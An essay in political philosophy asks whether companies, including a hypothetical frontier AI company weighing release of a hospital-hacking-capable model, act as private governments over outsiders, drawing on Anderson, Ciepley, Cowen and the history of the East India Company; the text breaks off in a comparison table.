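# Technology companies as private governments over outsiders

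## What it would mean for a company to govern someone

In political philosophy, private government means rule over people who have no say in it. The best-known use of the term concerns companies. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that a large firm governs the people under its control in something like the way a state governs its citizens. Most of this work deals with employees, and some with merchants and customers who cannot do without a firm's services. The case is harder to make for people who have no dealings with the company. Suppose a company decides to build or release something dangerous, and part of the risk falls on people in other countries who never worked for it, bought from it or agreed to anything. Does the company rule those people, or does it only affect them, as a careless driver affects a pedestrian?

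*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) raises a version of this question through Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). In the novel, a billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to spread sulphur through the atmosphere and cool the planet, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. The American government is too dysfunctional to notice. Fung and Gray ask whether the countries that lose by the project should have any say even if the United States were well governed, stood to gain from it and fully supported it. In the novel, those countries have no democratic way to press their claim, and one of them sends soldiers. The billionaire changes the weather for people he has never met but gives them no instructions, so whether he governs them depends on what governing means.

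### Government, state and sovereignty

In everyday speech "the government" means the state. In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2017) argues that this usage is fairly recent and too narrow. By her definition, government exists wherever some people have authority to give others orders in some area of life, backed by sanctions such as prison or dismissal from a job. As evidence of the older usage, she cites John Adams's reply to his wife Abigail, who had asked him to "remember the ladies". Adams wrote that he had heard the American struggle had loosened "the bonds of government every where", and complained of disobedient children and apprentices, turbulent colleges and insolent slaves. He used "government" to include the authority of parents, masters, teachers and husbands.

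The American lawyer and economist Robert Lee Hale proposed a similar test, under which government exists when one person or group can tell others what to do and those others "have to obey or suffer a penalty". The legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes it in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. The two definitions differ over a mugger, who briefly passes Hale's test because he can make his victim obey or suffer, but who has no authority over anyone. The difference matters for companies, which have no recognised right to command strangers abroad but may have a good deal of power over them.

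A state is one kind of government. Anderson takes her account of the state from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as a compulsory organisation that claims a monopoly on deciding when force is legitimate within a territory. A school or a firm can govern without either feature, since people join and leave it, and it calls the police when it needs force.

Sovereignty is a stronger idea still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command, not just the power to make people obey. A police chief or a corporate executive has authority, but it isn't supreme because each holds it under somebody else's. A sovereign's authority is territorial in that it covers whoever lives inside the borders. In debates about companies, "sovereignty" often has the slightly wider sense of final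 authority over a territory or a people. In either sense, a company could govern some people without being sovereign over them, as an ordinary employer does when it gives orders under a state's law. Someone who claims that a firm rules outsiders therefore does not have to prove that the firm outranks the United States.

Anderson argues that a government can be private because nothing is private in itself, only private *to* some people and *from* others. A private club's accounts are none of a stranger's business, but members can read them, question them and remove the treasurer. States can also be private or public in this sense. It took centuries of struggle to make the state public, and authoritarian rulers still treat affairs of state as their own private concern. "Private government" can sound like a contradiction to people who share the view of Ken Cuccinelli, a former attorney general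 of Virginia whom Anderson quotes. He pictures liberty as a pie divided between government and citizens, so that whatever the government takes, the citizens lose. On that picture, private life begins where government ends, and a private body cannot govern anybody.

On this account, a government is private with respect to people it can command and punish but who have no say in how it operates and no standing to have their interests counted. This doesn't depend on whether the state helps run it, so a dictatorship is a private government to its subjects, while a cooperative that its workers really control is a public one to them. Anderson adds that governments can be more or less private, since laws, social norms and other pressures can check a private ruler's power.

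A private club excludes strangers from its decisions as firmly as a dictator excludes his subjects, but nobody would call it the strangers' government, because it gives them no orders. People abroad whom a company endangers also have no part in its decisions. The dispute is over whether the company does anything to them that counts as governing.

### Affected and subjected

A company's members, in a broad sense, are the people tied to it by a role or an agreement, such as employees, shareholders and users. Everyone else is an outsider. A company's home state is the country that incorporates it and regulates it most, and the people of any other country are a foreign public. Membership does not depend on nationality, so members can be foreigners and outsiders can live in the home state.

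A decision *affects* people when it changes their interests, for better or worse. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a person who chooses whom to marry may deeply affect the rejected suitors and should be sensitive to their feelings, but the suitors get no vote. A decision *subjects* people when it puts them under a ruler's power in a way that calls for giving them a say. For example, a pupil is under the authority of a teacher, who tells him when he may leave his seat, sets his exams and can punish him. Some philosophers hold that a person is a subject because the orders claim to bind him, and others that he is a subject because of the threat behind them.

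The choice between those two readings often makes little difference for people who live abroad. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, observes that a foreign state's decisions normally neither bind such people in law nor expose them to coercion. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out, however, that states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that claim to apply to everyone everywhere. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that such laws subject the whole world in the sense that matters. He remarks that few non-Americans will have known that the United States might charge them for offences they could hypothetically commit, whereas real subjection shapes a person's life by opening some options and shutting others. By that standard, remote and hypothetical threats do not subject anyone, but a power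 that shapes people's lives might, and a company might shape them a great deal without passing any laws.

### Four people and one AI model

An invented case brings these distinctions together. A company in San Francisco develops the most capable general AI models, as other frontier AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. It is partway through training a new model, and its tests show that the model could help attackers disable hospitals by finding weak points in their computer systems. The directors must decide whether to finish the training and, if they do, whether to release the model. They also plan a defensive version that finds the same weak points so that hospitals can repair them. Because attackers could use that version too, the directors will give it only to hospitals they choose.

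The first person is an engineer at the company. Her manager can assign her to the model and dismiss her if she refuses. She also lives near hospitals that the model could help to disable, so the decision affects her both as an employee and as a resident. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña describe workers in the same position at a badly run waste incinerator, who breathe the same fumes as the neighbours but also have to take the company's orders.

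The second is a man in Germany who pays for the company's chatbot. He has accepted its terms of use, and the company can change those terms, restrict what the chatbot will do for him or close his account. He is a member of the company in the broad sense, though he belongs to a foreign public. He can cancel his subscription if he dislikes how the company behaves, but that does not help the hospital in his town.

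A hospital administrator in Kenya applied for the defensive version, and the company turned her down. She is an outsider because a refused request creates no agreement. The company gave her no orders and made no threats, but it holds something her hospital needs and decided that she should not have it, and she has nowhere to appeal.

The fourth person, a farmer in Bolivia, has never used the company's products and may not know it exists. The nearest hospital keeps its records and runs its equipment on the kind of software the model can break. He has no contract to end and no application to make. If the directors release the model, the hospital is more likely to be shut on the day he needs it, though neither he nor they can say with any confidence how much more likely.

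The farmer's case is in one respect weaker than the case of the people downwind of the Texan gun. The billionaire's sulphur changes their weather directly, but the model harms the farmer only if criminals choose to use it against a hospital like his. An ordinary ruler also wants something from his subjects, such as taxes, labour or good behaviour, whereas the company neither wants nor needs anything from the farmer. However, he has less protection than anyone else in the example, since the engineer can resign, the German can cancel and the administrator at least knows whom to write to.

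### What hangs on the answer

On a common view, rulers owe their subjects a justification for what they impose and a say in deciding it. Miller bases the claim to a say on personal autonomy. Enforceable laws shape the whole course of a life, and such power carries a risk of domination, so subjects need a voice and a vote to give them some protection. People who are merely affected by a decision can demand less. The decision-makers owe their interests due consideration, much as a selection committee owes job candidates a fair judgment but not seats on the committee. Miller accepts that strong interests sometimes entitle people to a hearing, and more rarely to a place among those who decide. Most people would add that decision-makers also owe those affected ordinary duties of care, and compensation when care fails.

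The practical difference between affecting someone and governing him is easiest to see when the company behaves well. Suppose the directors bring in outside testers, delay the release for a year, pay for repairs at hospitals in poorer countries and set money aside for victims. If the company only affects the farmer, he has little left to complain about. If it governs him, he still has a complaint, even if no attack ever comes, because people he cannot question or remove have decided how much danger he should live with.

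Both halves of the common view are open to doubt. Valentini separates *who* should decide from *how* they should decide, and argues that affected interests mostly bear on how. Deciders should generally take those interests into account, and whether the people affected should also get a vote depends on the circumstances. Valentini also doubts that being under someone's power always entitles a person to a say. A teacher need not consult her pupils before she sets an exam, and a householder who has the police remove an intruder need not give the intruder a part in the decision. If that is right, showing that the company rules the farmer would not be enough to show that he should have a vote in its affairs.

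Outsiders can also ask for less than a vote. Fung and Gray count a right to speak before a council as a form of influence, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review the effects of their decisions as a weaker one. A Bolivian health ministry could ask for such a duty now. A vote for everyone a software release might endanger is much harder to picture, and critics of the idea that affected people deserve a say often raise this point.

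### The competing positions

Anderson locates private government mainly in the workplace, where managers give orders and can dismiss those who disobey. The political theorist David Ciepley calls the corporation a "franchise government", a privately run body whose governing powers come from the state that charters it. Pasquale argues in his LPE Project essay that platform companies such as Amazon aspire to "functional sovereignty", or rule over an activity such as online selling instead of over a territory. Many theorists of domination, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), hold that unchecked power over other people wrongs them even when its holder leaves them alone. Their view gives a reason to think that a company can rule outsiders without ever giving them an order.

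González-Ricoy and Magaña hold that companies command their workers but have a different kind of power over third parties, whose complaints may be just as strong. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, instead defends giving a say in a corporation to everyone its decisions affect. On a last view, the company's home government has the final say over the release because it can forbid it, so the farmer's complaint may be with Washington. The political scientist Robert Dahl once reported a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should be allowed to take part in United States elections.

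## Employers as private governments

Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American employers not only have power over their workers but govern them as dictators do. She made the argument in two lectures at Princeton University, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson 2015), which became the core of her book *Private Government*. The book also includes comments from four critics and her reply. Anderson is concerned with employees, but her argument rests on a test that can be applied to anyone over whom a company has power.

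### The dictatorship at work

Anderson asks her readers to picture a country where almost everyone has a superior to obey. Orders can change without notice, and nobody can appeal them. The rulers may read people's e-mail, search their bodies, tell them how to dress and what language to speak, and punish them for their politics or their choice of partner. The country is communist, because its government owns all the means of production except labour and runs the economy by a central plan. The government cannot imprison or execute anyone, and its usual punishment is exile. People are free to emigrate, but most can only move to another similar dictatorship.

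Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* describes an imaginary country that punishes people with exile and is ruled by a dictator whom an oligarchy appoints. Anderson expects most Americans to say that its people are unfree, but argues that most Americans already work under such a government. In the workplace, the dictator is the chief executive, the oligarchy is the board of directors, and exile is being fired. The firm owns the assets, and its managers draw up the plan that everyone below them carries out.

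Anderson grants that few employers use all these powers at once, and says that market pressure, social norms and decency keep most bosses from doing everything they could. Her claim is about what the law lets them do. Under the American rule of employment at will, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none, including conduct outside work, apart from exceptions such as discrimination and union activity. In the early twentieth century the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors unannounced to workers' homes, and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept the house clean, stayed sober and took in no lodgers. Anderson reports that even now only about half of American workers have any legal protection for what they say off duty.

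Ronald Coase, who founded the economic theory of the firm, argued that firms have managers because directing people is often cheaper than bargaining with them over every task. No contract can list everything a worker might have to do, so the manager's authority has to be open-ended. Anderson accepts this, but denies that it explains why an employer should control a worker's Facebook posts or vote, which have nothing to do with efficient production. In her view, the state chose to give employers that control when it wrote a default contract under which workers give up every right not reserved to them by statute.

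### Orders, and whose business they are

Anderson defines a private government as an authority that can give a person orders and punish him for disobeying, and that treats what it orders and why it punishes as none of his business across a wide range of cases. A firm that has to give reasons for a dismissal is a less private government than one that can dismiss people without explanation.

Anderson calls a matter private from somebody, or "none of your business", if that person lacks at least one of three things: a right to know about it, standing for his interests when others decide it, or a right to take part in the decision or call the deciders to account. She adds that information usually reaches many more people than standing or a say in the decision does. If the San Francisco company published every test it ran on its new model, the farmer in Bolivia could read about the danger to his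 hospital, but the decision to release the model would remain as private from him as before.

### Which freedom private government removes

Anderson distinguishes three kinds of freedom. People have negative freedom when nobody interferes with what they do, and positive freedom when they have a rich set of options that they can use. They have republican freedom when nobody dominates them, meaning that they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. A person can have one kind without another. Someone alone on a desert island has complete negative and republican freedom but hardly any positive freedom, because the only thing to do is eat coconuts. A king's favourite may have money, leisure and licence to do as he likes, but he has no republican freedom, because the king can throw him into a dungeon on a whim.

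The republican idea of freedom comes from Rome. *Domination and Subordination*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), explains that Roman writers took the slave as the model of an unfree person, no matter how much latitude the master allowed. Private government takes away republican freedom. It usually reduces negative freedom too, but a worker with an easygoing boss may lose little negative freedom and still be unfree in the republican sense, since only the boss's good nature protects him.

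A law that restrains employers can therefore increase total freedom. A ban on firing people for their sexual orientation takes a little negative freedom from employers and gives workers more freedom of all three kinds. But the definition of republican freedom does not mention orders, so theorists of domination can apply it to people who have never taken orders from a boss.

### The survey behind "a quarter"

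Anderson writes that 25 percent of employees "understand that they are subject to dictatorship at work", and that another 55 percent or so are one oppressive decision away from finding out. Her note to the lecture traces the 25 percent to a poll that the Workplace Democracy Association publicised in June 2008. The Colorado Independent's *One-in-four workers describe employers as ‘petty tyrants’* (2008) reports that Zogby Interactive surveyed 2,475 people across the United States on 20–22 May 2008, with a margin of error of two percentage points, and found that 25 percent of working Americans describe their workplace as a dictatorship.

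That is weaker support than Anderson's sentence suggests. The poll was nine years old when the book came out, and the association behind it campaigns for giving workers more say. The newspaper's report gives the association's summary but not the question, so it is unclear whether respondents chose the word "dictatorship" themselves or agreed to it when the pollster offered it. In the same poll, 52 percent said their boss treated subordinates well. Respondents who described their office as a dictatorship may only have been complaining about a rude manager, not showing that they understood the legal power their employer had over them.

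Anderson's case doesn't depend on the figure, because employment at will covers contented workers too. The evidence that workers want a say is more relevant. She cites a finding that 85 percent of American workers would like management and workers to run firms jointly. *What Do Americans Want from Private Government?*, a later study inspired by her book, reports experimental evidence that Americans want workplace democracy.

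### Can workers just leave?

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer. Either side can end the relationship, and telling an employee to type a letter is like telling the grocer to sell you tuna. Anderson replies that by this logic Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate. Selling labour also differs from selling tuna because the worker has to be there to supply it, which puts him under the employer's control. Quitting is not equivalent to being fired either, because the boss keeps his position and the worker usually forfeits unemployment insurance.

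In *Tanner lecture comment*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2015), one of the book's four commentators, puts the objection in practical terms. He worries little about a company's dictatorial power if its workers can leave easily, and he thinks many can. The best study he knows found that Walmart, the country's largest private employer, has little power to hold wages down in most regions. Large firms pay more than small ones and tend to be more tolerant. Even an employer whose workers cannot easily leave may prefer to keep the workplace pleasant so that it can pay lower wages. He also thinks that a manager's freedom to fire benefits workers and customers more than the occasional abuse harms them, and that many people fired over Facebook posts had made their colleagues' lives worse.

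But Cowen grants that many workers would lose too much by leaving their jobs, because their health insurance, pensions and immigration status are tied to them. Anderson adds that some contracts forbid workers to join a competitor. These clauses bind nearly half of technical professionals and have spread to sandwich makers and hairstylists. In *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, a later paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, Cetty goes through the economists' objections one by one. He argues that most of them depend on an unstated assumption of full employment, which the economy rarely reaches, and that critics who dismiss employers' market power rely on an outdated idea of it.

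Anderson recalls in the preface to Cetty's paper that, during the pandemic, hospitals fired health workers for complaining that they had no protective equipment, and some forbade staff to bring their own. How much a worker loses by leaving a job depends greatly on the person and the year. Cetty argues persuasively that a model that assumes everyone has another job waiting understates this loss, but this does not show that leaving is ruinous for most people.

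Anderson has a further reply that would hold even if workers could leave their jobs without loss. Under the common law of coverture, a wife could not own property or make contracts in her own name, and her husband could confine and beat her. If that law had been changed only to let either spouse divorce at will and let couples write their own terms before marrying, women would still have had good reason to object, because men would have had nearly all the bargaining power. Anderson says that consent to one option cannot justify the set of options. Workers who can choose only among dictatorships are in the same position as citizens of the Eastern bloc would have been if they could emigrate only to other countries behind the Iron Curtain.

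This seems right about justification, but it doesn't answer Cowen's point about trade-offs. If worker control made everyone much poorer, people might sensibly put up with bosses. *Equality, Efficiency, and Hierarchy in the Workplace* takes the middle position that a workplace hierarchy can be tolerable without being justified.

### Is a manager a ruler?

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Niko Kolodny, the philosopher among the commentators, is unpersuaded by Anderson's redefinition of "government" and sees little gain in describing firms as governments with subjects, especially for anyone who hopes to bring democracy into them. A reviewer for the Independent Institute argues that the state is heavily armed and that it is harder for a poor citizen to leave his country than for a poor worker to leave his job.

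Anderson concedes that employers have weaker sanctions than states and are easier to leave, but replies that employers regulate people far more closely than a democratic state regulates anyone outside prisons and the armed forces. Traffic laws let drivers choose their destination, route and purpose, while Walmart tells its drivers what to collect, where to take it and which road to use. The contrast supports Anderson by showing how intrusive managers are, but it also supports Kolodny by showing that managers' orders serve a particular task, unlike the laws of a free country.

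Some would go further and say that giving orders needn't involve ruling at all. When a surgeon asks a nurse for a clamp, the two are dividing up a job. *Subjection to Authority in the Workplace* takes this idea from economists and concludes that accounts like Anderson's, which rest on orders backed by sanctions, misplace the problem. On this view, workers are subjects because society is arranged so that most of them must work under some boss, whatever any particular boss tells them.

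Kolodny has since moved his argument away from freedom. His later paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a claim against inferiority, meaning a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2023 book, *The Pecking Order*, he thinks a state or a firm can avoid the objectionable kind of hierarchy if its officials have no more discretion than their office needs and those under their power have an equal opportunity to influence it. This brings him closer to Anderson than his quarrel with her vocabulary suggests, since she too wants the governed to have influence. In her own book, she replied that workplace governance is "a problem of government, not of markets or 'freedom of contract'". The label does help in one way, because it prompts people to ask who answers to whom, a question that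 talk of contracts tends to discourage.

### Workers without bosses

Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, accepts that Anderson describes the traditional firm well, but asks whether that kind of firm is disappearing. His example is a taxi drivers' strike against Donald Trump's travel ban. Uber switched off its surge pricing at the time, and critics accused it of helping to break the strike. If Uber is seen as a firm with employees, it only made rides cheaper for customers. But its drivers respond to prices rather than commands, so lower fares also gave them less reason to drive. Singer concludes that gig work raises urgent problems that the idea of private government does not capture.

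In an interview about *Private Government*, Anderson grants that Uber and Lyft drivers have significant autonomy, especially over their hours. She distinguishes them from agency workers, who may spend years doing the same job as the employee beside them for less money and with no security. She also notes that some firms call their staff independent contractors to escape labour law. In 2014 a federal appeals court found that FedEx had misclassified thousands of its California drivers in this way, using a test of whether the company controlled their work. Cetty adds that gig work accounts for a tiny share of employment.

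The trend Singer noticed extends beyond gig work, though. LPE Project's *Workplace Autocracy in an Era of Fissuring* describes companies that increasingly buy from contractors what their own employees could have made. Its examples include McDonald's franchises and the Chinese factories that assemble Apple's products. The more work companies contract out, the fewer people they command directly, so under a theory based on commands they govern less, even where their power over people's livelihoods has not weakened.

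### What the test says about the four people

The engineer in San Francisco meets both of Anderson's conditions. Her manager can fire her for disobeying orders, and the directors owe her no explanation of why they want the model built. She is better placed than most workers because California is one of the few states that ban noncompete clauses, so she could join a rival. But if her right to stay in the country depends on her job, leaving could mean losing that right as well as her salary.

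The answer is less clear for the German subscriber. The company writes the terms of use without him and can close his account if he breaks them, which looks like an order backed by a sanction over a small part of his life. Yet the grocer comparison, which fails for workers, fits him rather well, because he can stop paying and lose only a convenience. Cetty, answering a similar objection, argues that people accept unequal terms when they join a church or a book club, but that employment differs because it is central to a person's life and ability to thrive. If the subscriber's livelihood depended on the chatbot, losing the account would be much more like losing a job.

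The company refused to give the defensive model to the administrator in Kenya, but it did not give her an order. Its ownership of the model does put a duty on her, since she may not take the model without permission and a court could punish her if she did. Anderson observes that every property right puts a duty like this on everyone else. If one woman owns a parcel of land, seven billion people must keep off it unless she lets them on. If such a duty were enough to make the company the administrator's government, anyone who owned a small plot of land would be a government over everyone else.

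Nobody has ordered the farmer to do anything. He has no more say in the company's decisions than the engineer has, and no better claim to have his interests counted. But the company does not command him, so on Anderson's definition it is not his government, private or otherwise. The checks that soften private government for other people don't protect him either. Singer points out that competition restrains managers, because ignoring the market's signals is dangerous for them. The company would like to keep the German's subscription and the engineer's skills, but the farmer has nothing to withhold from it.

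The rival account, that workers are subjects of a whole social arrangement, does not show that the farmer is a subject either. The arrangement makes people workers by compelling them to work for a boss, but neither the company nor the AI industry compels the farmer to do anything.

### Could employees protect outsiders?

Anderson names four ways to protect people under any government: exit, the rule of law, constitutional rights and voice. She thinks nothing can replace voice, because rights set only a minimum and leave the people governed out of the decisions. If the engineer and her colleagues had a real say over the release, they might use it on behalf of people who have none.

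In July 2026 some employees of AI companies tried to be heard by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The speed at which companies develop the most capable models matters a good deal to people outside them, and employees know things about that work that outsiders do not. But directors are free to ignore an open letter, and signing it gave the employees no vote on any model. Employees who sign such a letter also have only the protection the law gives to workers' speech, which in much of the United States is very little.

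Staff could instead elect some of the directors, as workers do in Germany under codetermination. Anderson calls the German model highly successful, though she does not insist on any one design. Cowen cites a study that put its cost at about 26 percent of shareholder value. The benefit to outsiders depends mainly on whether workers share their interests, and sometimes they do. Anderson's preface to Cetty's paper describes American meatpacking plants that became a major source of rural Covid outbreaks. The owners lobbied the Trump administration to keep the plants open against the wishes of local health authorities, and won permission to run the slaughter lines faster, which crowded the workers closer together. Workers with a vote on line speed would probably have protected their neighbours as well as themselves.

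The engineer likewise shares a danger with her neighbours, since she too may need one of the hospitals the model could disable. Her interests overlap less with the farmer's. Cowen notes that in firms where workers have a say, employment tends to be steadier and wages more volatile, which suggests that workers use their influence to keep their jobs. If abandoning the model put jobs at risk, or if the staff held shares that would lose value with every month of delay, a staff vote could easily favour release. The engineer might still vote against release out of concern for people in Bolivia. That would make the farmer safer, but his safety would depend on her conscience, much as the freedom of a worker with a kind boss depends on the boss's good nature.

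Anderson's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. In her reply to Cowen, which the class-blog post *Anderson on Workplace Democracy* (2023) quotes, she objected to other people deciding what workers really want and wrote that we should "let workers speak for themselves" within a system of governance that gives them a voice. The farmer could object in the same way to workers speaking for him, because he would have no say in choosing them unless the firm's electorate included everyone its decisions affect, as Stehr proposes.

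## Corporations as bodies created by public charter

Anderson's argument applies to employers of any size, but David Ciepley writes only about corporations. In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), he argues that corporations have powers like a government's because the state granted them legal personhood and authority over the people inside them. If he is right, the public that granted these powers can ask for something in return. People in other countries granted nothing, so the theory might give them a weaker claim on the company than people in the country that did.

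### What people cannot arrange by contract

A partnership is the simplest way for several people to run a business together. The partners own the firm's property jointly. A partner who leaves can take out her share, and if she runs up private debts, her creditors can go after the firm's assets. A corporation works differently because the law treats it as a separate person, able to own property, sign contracts and outlive all its founders.

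Suppose a large shareholder in the San Francisco company gambles away his fortune. His creditors can take his shares but not the company's computers, a protection lawyers call entity shielding. He can't withdraw his investment either, a restriction known as asset lock-in, so he can only get his money back by selling his shares. Limited liability protects him from the company's debts, so he can lose no more than he paid for his stake.

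The founders could try to write all this into contracts, but entity shielding would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend money to any shareholder, including unknown future lenders. Ciepley took this point from the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, who still called shareholders the owners of the firm. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, an essay for the LPE Project, he replies that if the law separates the company's property from the shareholders', then the two have different owners. The company owns its assets, and the shareholders own only their shares.

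Ciepley argues that a board's authority comes from the charter, the document by which the state creates the corporation, and that the state has in this way delegated some of its own power to govern. A shopkeeper can tell her staff what to do because she owns the shop and lets them in on condition that they follow instructions. Directors don't own the company's property, and they can't have got the right to control it from shareholders, who don't own it either. Ciepley also points out that a board exists and starts running the firm before it has issued any stock. "The board creates the stockholders," he writes.

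Ciepley therefore calls the corporation a "franchise government". As with a restaurant franchise, private people put up the money and run the business, but they use something that belongs to someone else, subject to conditions. He thinks the corporation is neither public nor private and needs its own legal category. In his view, treating it as a private association of property owners gives it rights it should not have and makes it less responsible.

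A franchise government rules insiders. In *Political theories of the business corporation* (2022), the philosopher Rutger Claassen lists the right to impose rules on a corporation's members among the powers that come with legal personality. Ciepley describes workers as "the subjects of the board's government", and asks whether the American Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government might entitle them to elect the board. An ordinary charter gives directors no authority over outsiders, such as the engineer's neighbours or a farmer in Bolivia.

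The idea that corporations borrow their power from the state is much older than Ciepley's work. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished bodies politic, which the sovereign creates with powers limited in writing, from private bodies, which subjects set up among themselves. He also listed having a great number of corporations among the infirmities of a state, describing them as lesser commonwealths inside a greater one and comparing them to worms in a man's gut.

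### The firm as a web of contracts

Many economists deny that a corporation is a government. The best-known statement of their view is a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling that describes the firm as a "legal fiction which serves as a nexus for contracting relationships" (quoted in Langlois 2026, *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*). Suppliers, staff, lenders and customers each have an agreement with this legal fiction, and Jensen and Meckling saw little sense in asking who is inside the firm and who is outside. On this view, the firm has no purpose of its own, so it cannot be faulted for neglecting a public purpose.

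On this view, directors should serve the shareholders because everyone else can protect themselves by contract, while shareholders receive only what is left over. Claassen notes that this argument holds only if the firm does not harm third parties whom contracts can't protect, or if the government makes rules that protect them. The farmer is one of these third parties. Under the theory, the government should protect him, but the government with power over the San Francisco company is not his own.

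The historian Robert Hessen gave the contract view a moral defence in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979). He argued that founders create a corporation by agreeing with one another, and that the state only registers the agreement, much as it records a marriage. Limited liability, on this account, is a term that lenders accept when they choose to deal with the company. That argument works for a bank, which can read the accounts and charge more interest, but not for someone the company injures, who never agreed to anything. Hessen answered that whoever controls a business should be personally liable for its wrongs, but that passive investors should not be. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, does more than register them, since its attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers.

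Langlois gives up the pure contract view, since he accepts that only law can separate a company's assets from its shareholders' assets. But he denies that this gives the public any special claim. He thinks a general rule that lets anyone incorporate is very different from a charter that a ruler writes for one company. He calls the theory that corporations hold a concession from the state "long-discredited". This is too strong, because Claassen describes a revival of the theory among political theorists and lawyers.

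Langlois has still found the weakest point in the charter argument. Early in the nineteenth century, American legislatures chartered companies for specific purposes, such as building a canal or running a bank, and could refuse to grant a charter. General incorporation laws now let anyone who completes the formalities form a corporation. Ciepley, whom Claassen quotes, answers that business incorporation is still "a state program for economic growth". A programme can be open to all, but this one has such a broad purpose that almost any profitable company could claim to serve it.

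### If markets depend on the state too

In *The Corporation's Governmental Provenance and Its Significance* (2018), Abraham Singer accepts that the state creates corporations but argues that this matters little, because markets and contracts need government as well. A landlord who owns fifty buildings in her own name relies on the courts to enforce her leases, just as a corporation relies on them to recognise it as a person. If the corporation owes the public something because the state made its business possible, so does she. And if the public may regulate her because of how she treats her tenants, it may regulate a corporation for the same sort of reason, without appealing to its charter. Singer also worries that concession theories, by insisting that corporations are public, make the rest of the market look private and let exploitative unincorporated businesses escape scrutiny.

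Claassen tries to turn this objection into an extension of Ciepley's theory. He argues in *Wealth creation without domination. The fiduciary duties of corporations* (2022) that if every business depends on the state, every business holds a concession, which the state grants so that businesses will create wealth. He distinguishes a rule, which limits a firm from outside, from a purpose, which should guide the firm's own choices. The state may step in when a father or a charity dominates people, but unlike a firm, neither acts under a public purpose. He concludes that a firm's directors owe the state, as the representative of society, a duty to create wealth and a further duty not to dominate others in the economy.

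This rescues the public's claim, but it gives up what was distinctive in Ciepley's theory, since a partnership would now owe the same duties as a corporation. Ciepley could give a better reply by appealing to limited liability. Property and contract law leave an owner liable for the harm his business does, so a sole trader whose workshop poisons a well may lose his house. Limited liability protects a company's shareholders from that loss. They could not have arranged this protection by contract, because everyone the company might harm would have had to agree to it.

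Langlois, who otherwise defends the corporation against its critics, thinks financial markets price limited liability into shares, but he concedes in a footnote that limiting what a company's owners owe to "involuntary creditors" would always require corporate law. He adds that Hansmann and Kraakman have argued for abolishing this protection. Ciepley mentions the moral hazard of any institution whose controllers aren't liable for what they do with it.

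This reply is harder for Singer to answer because it points to a benefit that the landlord with fifty buildings doesn't have. The benefit also affects outsiders. Suppose attackers used the San Francisco company's model to shut hospitals in thirty countries, and the courts awarded more in damages than the company owned. The shareholders wouldn't have to cover the shortfall from their own property, so the victims would go without the rest. People in Bolivia would bear part of the cost of a privilege that an American state had granted. It is hard to say how often this would matter, because the farmer would first have to persuade a court to hold the company liable for what criminals did with its model.

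### The company that ruled Bengal

Some chartered companies have ruled outsiders. Historians call them company-states because they collected taxes, tried cases and made war. Ciepley told Nic Paget-Clarke in *Government by Corporation* (2020) that England built its early empire through chartered corporations, whereas Spain and Portugal had relied on the state. The largest was the East India Company.

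Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Ciepley describes it as at first a guild, whose members pooled their money for a voyage, dissolved the partnership when the ships came home and then formed a new one. The company could make rules and fine people who broke them, but the rules applied only to its own members and staff. The rival Dutch company kept its capital locked in and grew much larger, so in 1657 the English company locked in its capital too. Ciepley traces the modern business corporation to this competition for land and trade routes. A legal person that never died could accumulate property for generations, which no partnership could do.

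In a charter of 1661, Charles II gave the company the power to judge everyone who lived under it in its settlements, and to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. Hobbes had already noticed that merchants' monopolies harm foreigners, who have to sell at low prices and buy at high ones when they face a single buyer and a single seller. He did not count this against the monopolies, and thought that a company with a monopoly in foreign markets would be very profitable for the commonwealth, provided its members had to compete with one another at home.

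In 1757 the company's armies defeated the nawab of Bengal, and in 1764 they defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies. In August 1765 the emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa and to administer civil justice there, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The nawab remained responsible for criminal justice in name, but the company controlled him, and from 1772 it supervised a new system of civil and criminal courts. The company now ruled tens of millions of people, most of whom had never dealt with it.

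The company ruled Bengal as well as trading there, and it kept collecting the land tax during the famine of 1769–70, when a mere merchant would have taken his business elsewhere. Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, reported to London in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died and that the company had nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. By the early nineteenth century, the company had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indians.

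Parliament slowly brought the company under control. An Act of 1773 regulated its rule in Bengal, another in 1784 set a government board over its political affairs, and a third in 1833 ended its trade, leaving governing as its only business. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown in 1858. The company ceased to exist in 1874.

A frontier AI company has almost none of the powers that made the East India Company a ruler:

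| Power | East India Company in Bengal | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Collected land revenue from people who could not refuse | No. Subscribers pay fees and can cancel |
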